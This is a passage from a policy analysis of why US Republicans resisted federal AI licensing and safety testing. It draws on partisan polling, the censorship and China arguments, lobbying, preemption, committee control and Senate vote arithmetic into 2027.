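Other polls had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and two in three thought the government had done too little about AI, with little difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58% wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and the parties again agreed. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* also reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a University of Maryland survey, majorities of both parties supported five proposals to regulate AI, even though respondents were receptive to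 the argument that regulation would harm innovation (CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

Republicans became less worried about AI while the censorship argument was spreading. The share who were more concerned than excited fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while Democratic concern rose. In May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said in another poll that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring people in his party. That seems a likelier cause than the censorship argument, which gave people a reason to fear what government might do to AI but no reason to like the technology more.

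Pew also found that in March 2025 Republicans trusted federal AI regulation more than Democrats did, which suggests that Republican voters don't generally see it as a plot against their opinions. Trump had been president for two months, so the answer probably depends on who is in office. If so, Republicans' fear of a censoring regulator is partly a fear of a Democratic one, and it may return under a Democratic president.

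Senators consider how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. If three-quarters of Republicans mildly favour testing and a few activists and donors passionately oppose it, voting no may still be the safer choice. AI did become more important to voters in 2026. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres the same day, so many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills.

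### Do the words matter?

Republicans might accept a test called "security" and reject the same test called "safety". The administration seemed to assume something similar when it renamed the AI Safety Institute. Researchers could check by describing the same rule to randomly chosen groups of Republicans, telling each group that it is a safety rule, a security rule or a rule against bias, and comparing support. No such experiment on AI rules appears to have been published. Labels do matter on other issues. Some Republicans who oppose lessons called "critical race theory" would accept similar lessons under a plainer description.

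The AI Policy Institute's poll hints that the word "safety" did not seem to put Republicans off, as 72% of them supported compulsory "safety" testing before release and 65% supported "national security" testing. The gap was larger among Democrats, at 72% and 56%. But the questions differed in more than one word, and the institute does not state that it assigned the wordings at random.

Republican voters did not obviously object to fairness either. In March 2025 Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters whether they wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". They did, by 62% to 20%, and a majority of Republicans agreed, according to *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The poll did not include a version of the question without "fair", so it can't show whether the word reduced support.

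Jungherr and Rauchfleisch came closer to separating the meanings of safety. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) they asked 1,756 Americans how important four features were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran the survey in the first week of March 2024, days after Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people. The averages were:

| Feature | Average |
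|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 |
| Reducing bias, described with the words "fairness and equity" | 5.54 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 |

Americans made little distinction between blocking dangerous content and reducing bias, even at the height of the Gemini affair. They were much less supportive of using AI to portray society as it ought to be, which is closer to what critics meant by "woke AI". In the combined American and German samples, conservatives cared less than liberals about both safety and bias, but people who strongly supported free speech rated both slightly higher than others did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as equivalent to human speech. If they are right, the public had not yet adopted the premise of the House Republicans' report that control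 of AI is control of speech. But the question was about choosing a product, and a person can want a company to filter its chatbot but object to the government requiring it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study covering seven countries, found no link between political ideology and support for regulating AI. Respondents also chose between packages of rules with randomly varied features, and on average they preferred safety to innovation. But pooled results can hide a partisan gap in one country. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that AI had not become strongly polarising. Their experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, examined beliefs about the economy, not speech.

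There also appears to be no text analysis of how members of Congress talk about AI safety. Counting how often Republicans mentioned censorship, China or small businesses in speeches about AI each year would be the best check on the prediction about stated reasons. *C-QUERI* (2025) analysed questions at congressional hearings on all subjects and found that the parties' questions differed least in a few committees, including Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Republicans and Democrats on that committee often cosponsor technology bills, which fits the finding, but the finding is not specific to AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches in 33 parliaments, but only those on AI and work.

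### Other explanations

Competition with China is the reason Republicans gave most consistently, from Cruz's statement in 2023 to Trump's "HOAX" post in 2026. It applies to licensing because a licence could delay an American model while a Chinese company released its own. Change Research found in April 2026 that Republican voters opposed AI rules more than other voters did, but that more of them wanted rules than opposed them, even if the US lost its lead over China (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Competition with China also doesn't explain why Cruz fought the voluntary AI Safety Institute, which could not delay anybody. The complaint about "woke" government and the charge that large companies were writing the rules explain his opposition better, so the censorship argument probably did more damage to the institute than to licensing.

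The charge that licences protect large firms was aimed at licensing itself, and it could persuade people who had no objection to safety work. Even Microsoft's Brad Smith had acknowledged the danger. By 2026 many Democrats, including Warner and Lori Trahan, had also moved to other methods, though they had no reason to fear being called "woke". The closest Democratic proposal to a licence is a bill Ro Khanna plans to introduce, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy "unauthorized" systems. Democrats may have dropped licences partly because they expected Republicans to reject them, so the censorship argument may still have contributed to the change.

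The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. The industry was not united against licensing in 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. By May 2025 OpenAI's head had changed his mind, so licensing lost one of its best-known supporters. Republicans may also be more willing to listen to companies. When state legislators in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues ranked whose advice on AI mattered, Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But civil society and labour groups, as well as industry, resisted the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Even a full account of lobbying money would not show whether it changed votes or rewarded senators who already agreed.

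Preemption explains much of the delay in 2025 and 2026 but hardly any before that. In 2023 few states had AI laws that a federal bill might override. By 2025 Republican leaders wanted federal rules mainly to replace state ones, and so many of their colleagues disagreed that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's moratorium. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico (2026) that Republican voters were mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

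As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz had more influence than his one vote. Kraus calculated that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills in the Congress that began in 2025 had gone to his committee, compared with 16% and 9% for the next two committees. One was the testing bill that Hawley wrote with Richard Blumenthal. But Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired Commerce in 2023 and 2024, when Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, and they did not produce a licensing law either. Cruz's chairmanship can explain why a bill stalled in 2025, but not why none passed in the first sixteen months.

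None of these explanations covers the whole period. Republicans' general dislike of regulators, together with fear of losing to China, would probably have been enough to stop licensing in 2023. After that, the charge that licensing protected large firms made other methods more attractive, and preemption and Cruz's committee slowed the bills that used them. The censorship argument reinforced the dislike of regulators, but Republicans rarely gave it as their reason for opposing a binding rule.

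### Counting votes

Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators if everyone votes. The table shows how many Republicans a licensing bill would have needed if every Democrat and allied independent had supported it. Republicans had a 53–47 majority before the 2026 election (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026). The Democratic total for 2027 includes two senators allied with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

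| Senate | Democrats and allies | Republicans | Republicans needed for 60 | Republicans needed for 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 51 | 49 | 9 | 16 |
| 2025 | 47 | 53 | 13 | 20 |
| January 2027 | 56 | 44 | 4 | 11 |

Biden was unlikely to veto a safety bill from his own party in 2023, but the nine Republican votes it needed in the Senate would have been hard to get. The voluntary AI Safety Institute, a much milder idea, attracted only four Republican sponsors the following year. A bill would also have had to pass the House, where Republicans had a majority and Jim Jordan was investigating the government's contacts with technology companies. The censorship argument was decisive only if at least nine Republican senators and a Republican Speaker would otherwise have accepted licensing.

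In 2025 the bill would have needed Trump's signature and the votes of 13 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total. If Trump had vetoed it, it would have needed 20.

From January 2027, supporters will need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Hawley and John Kennedy have both proposed compulsory rules, and Todd Young and Roger Wicker backed the AI Safety Institute bill, so 60 votes for some kind of federal testing are within reach. A licence is more doubtful, since none of the four is promoting one now and some Democrats may prefer audits or liability. Cruz will also lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Two of the obstacles that licensing faced in 2025 will therefore shrink, but opponents can still use the argument about speech. If four Republicans can't be found even for a bill limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the holdouts cite censorship,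 the claim that the censorship argument stopped licensing will look stronger than it does today.

Trump's veto would still be a serious barrier. Overriding it would take votes from 11 Republican senators and, with Democrats holding at least 259 House seats, up to 31 Republican representatives.
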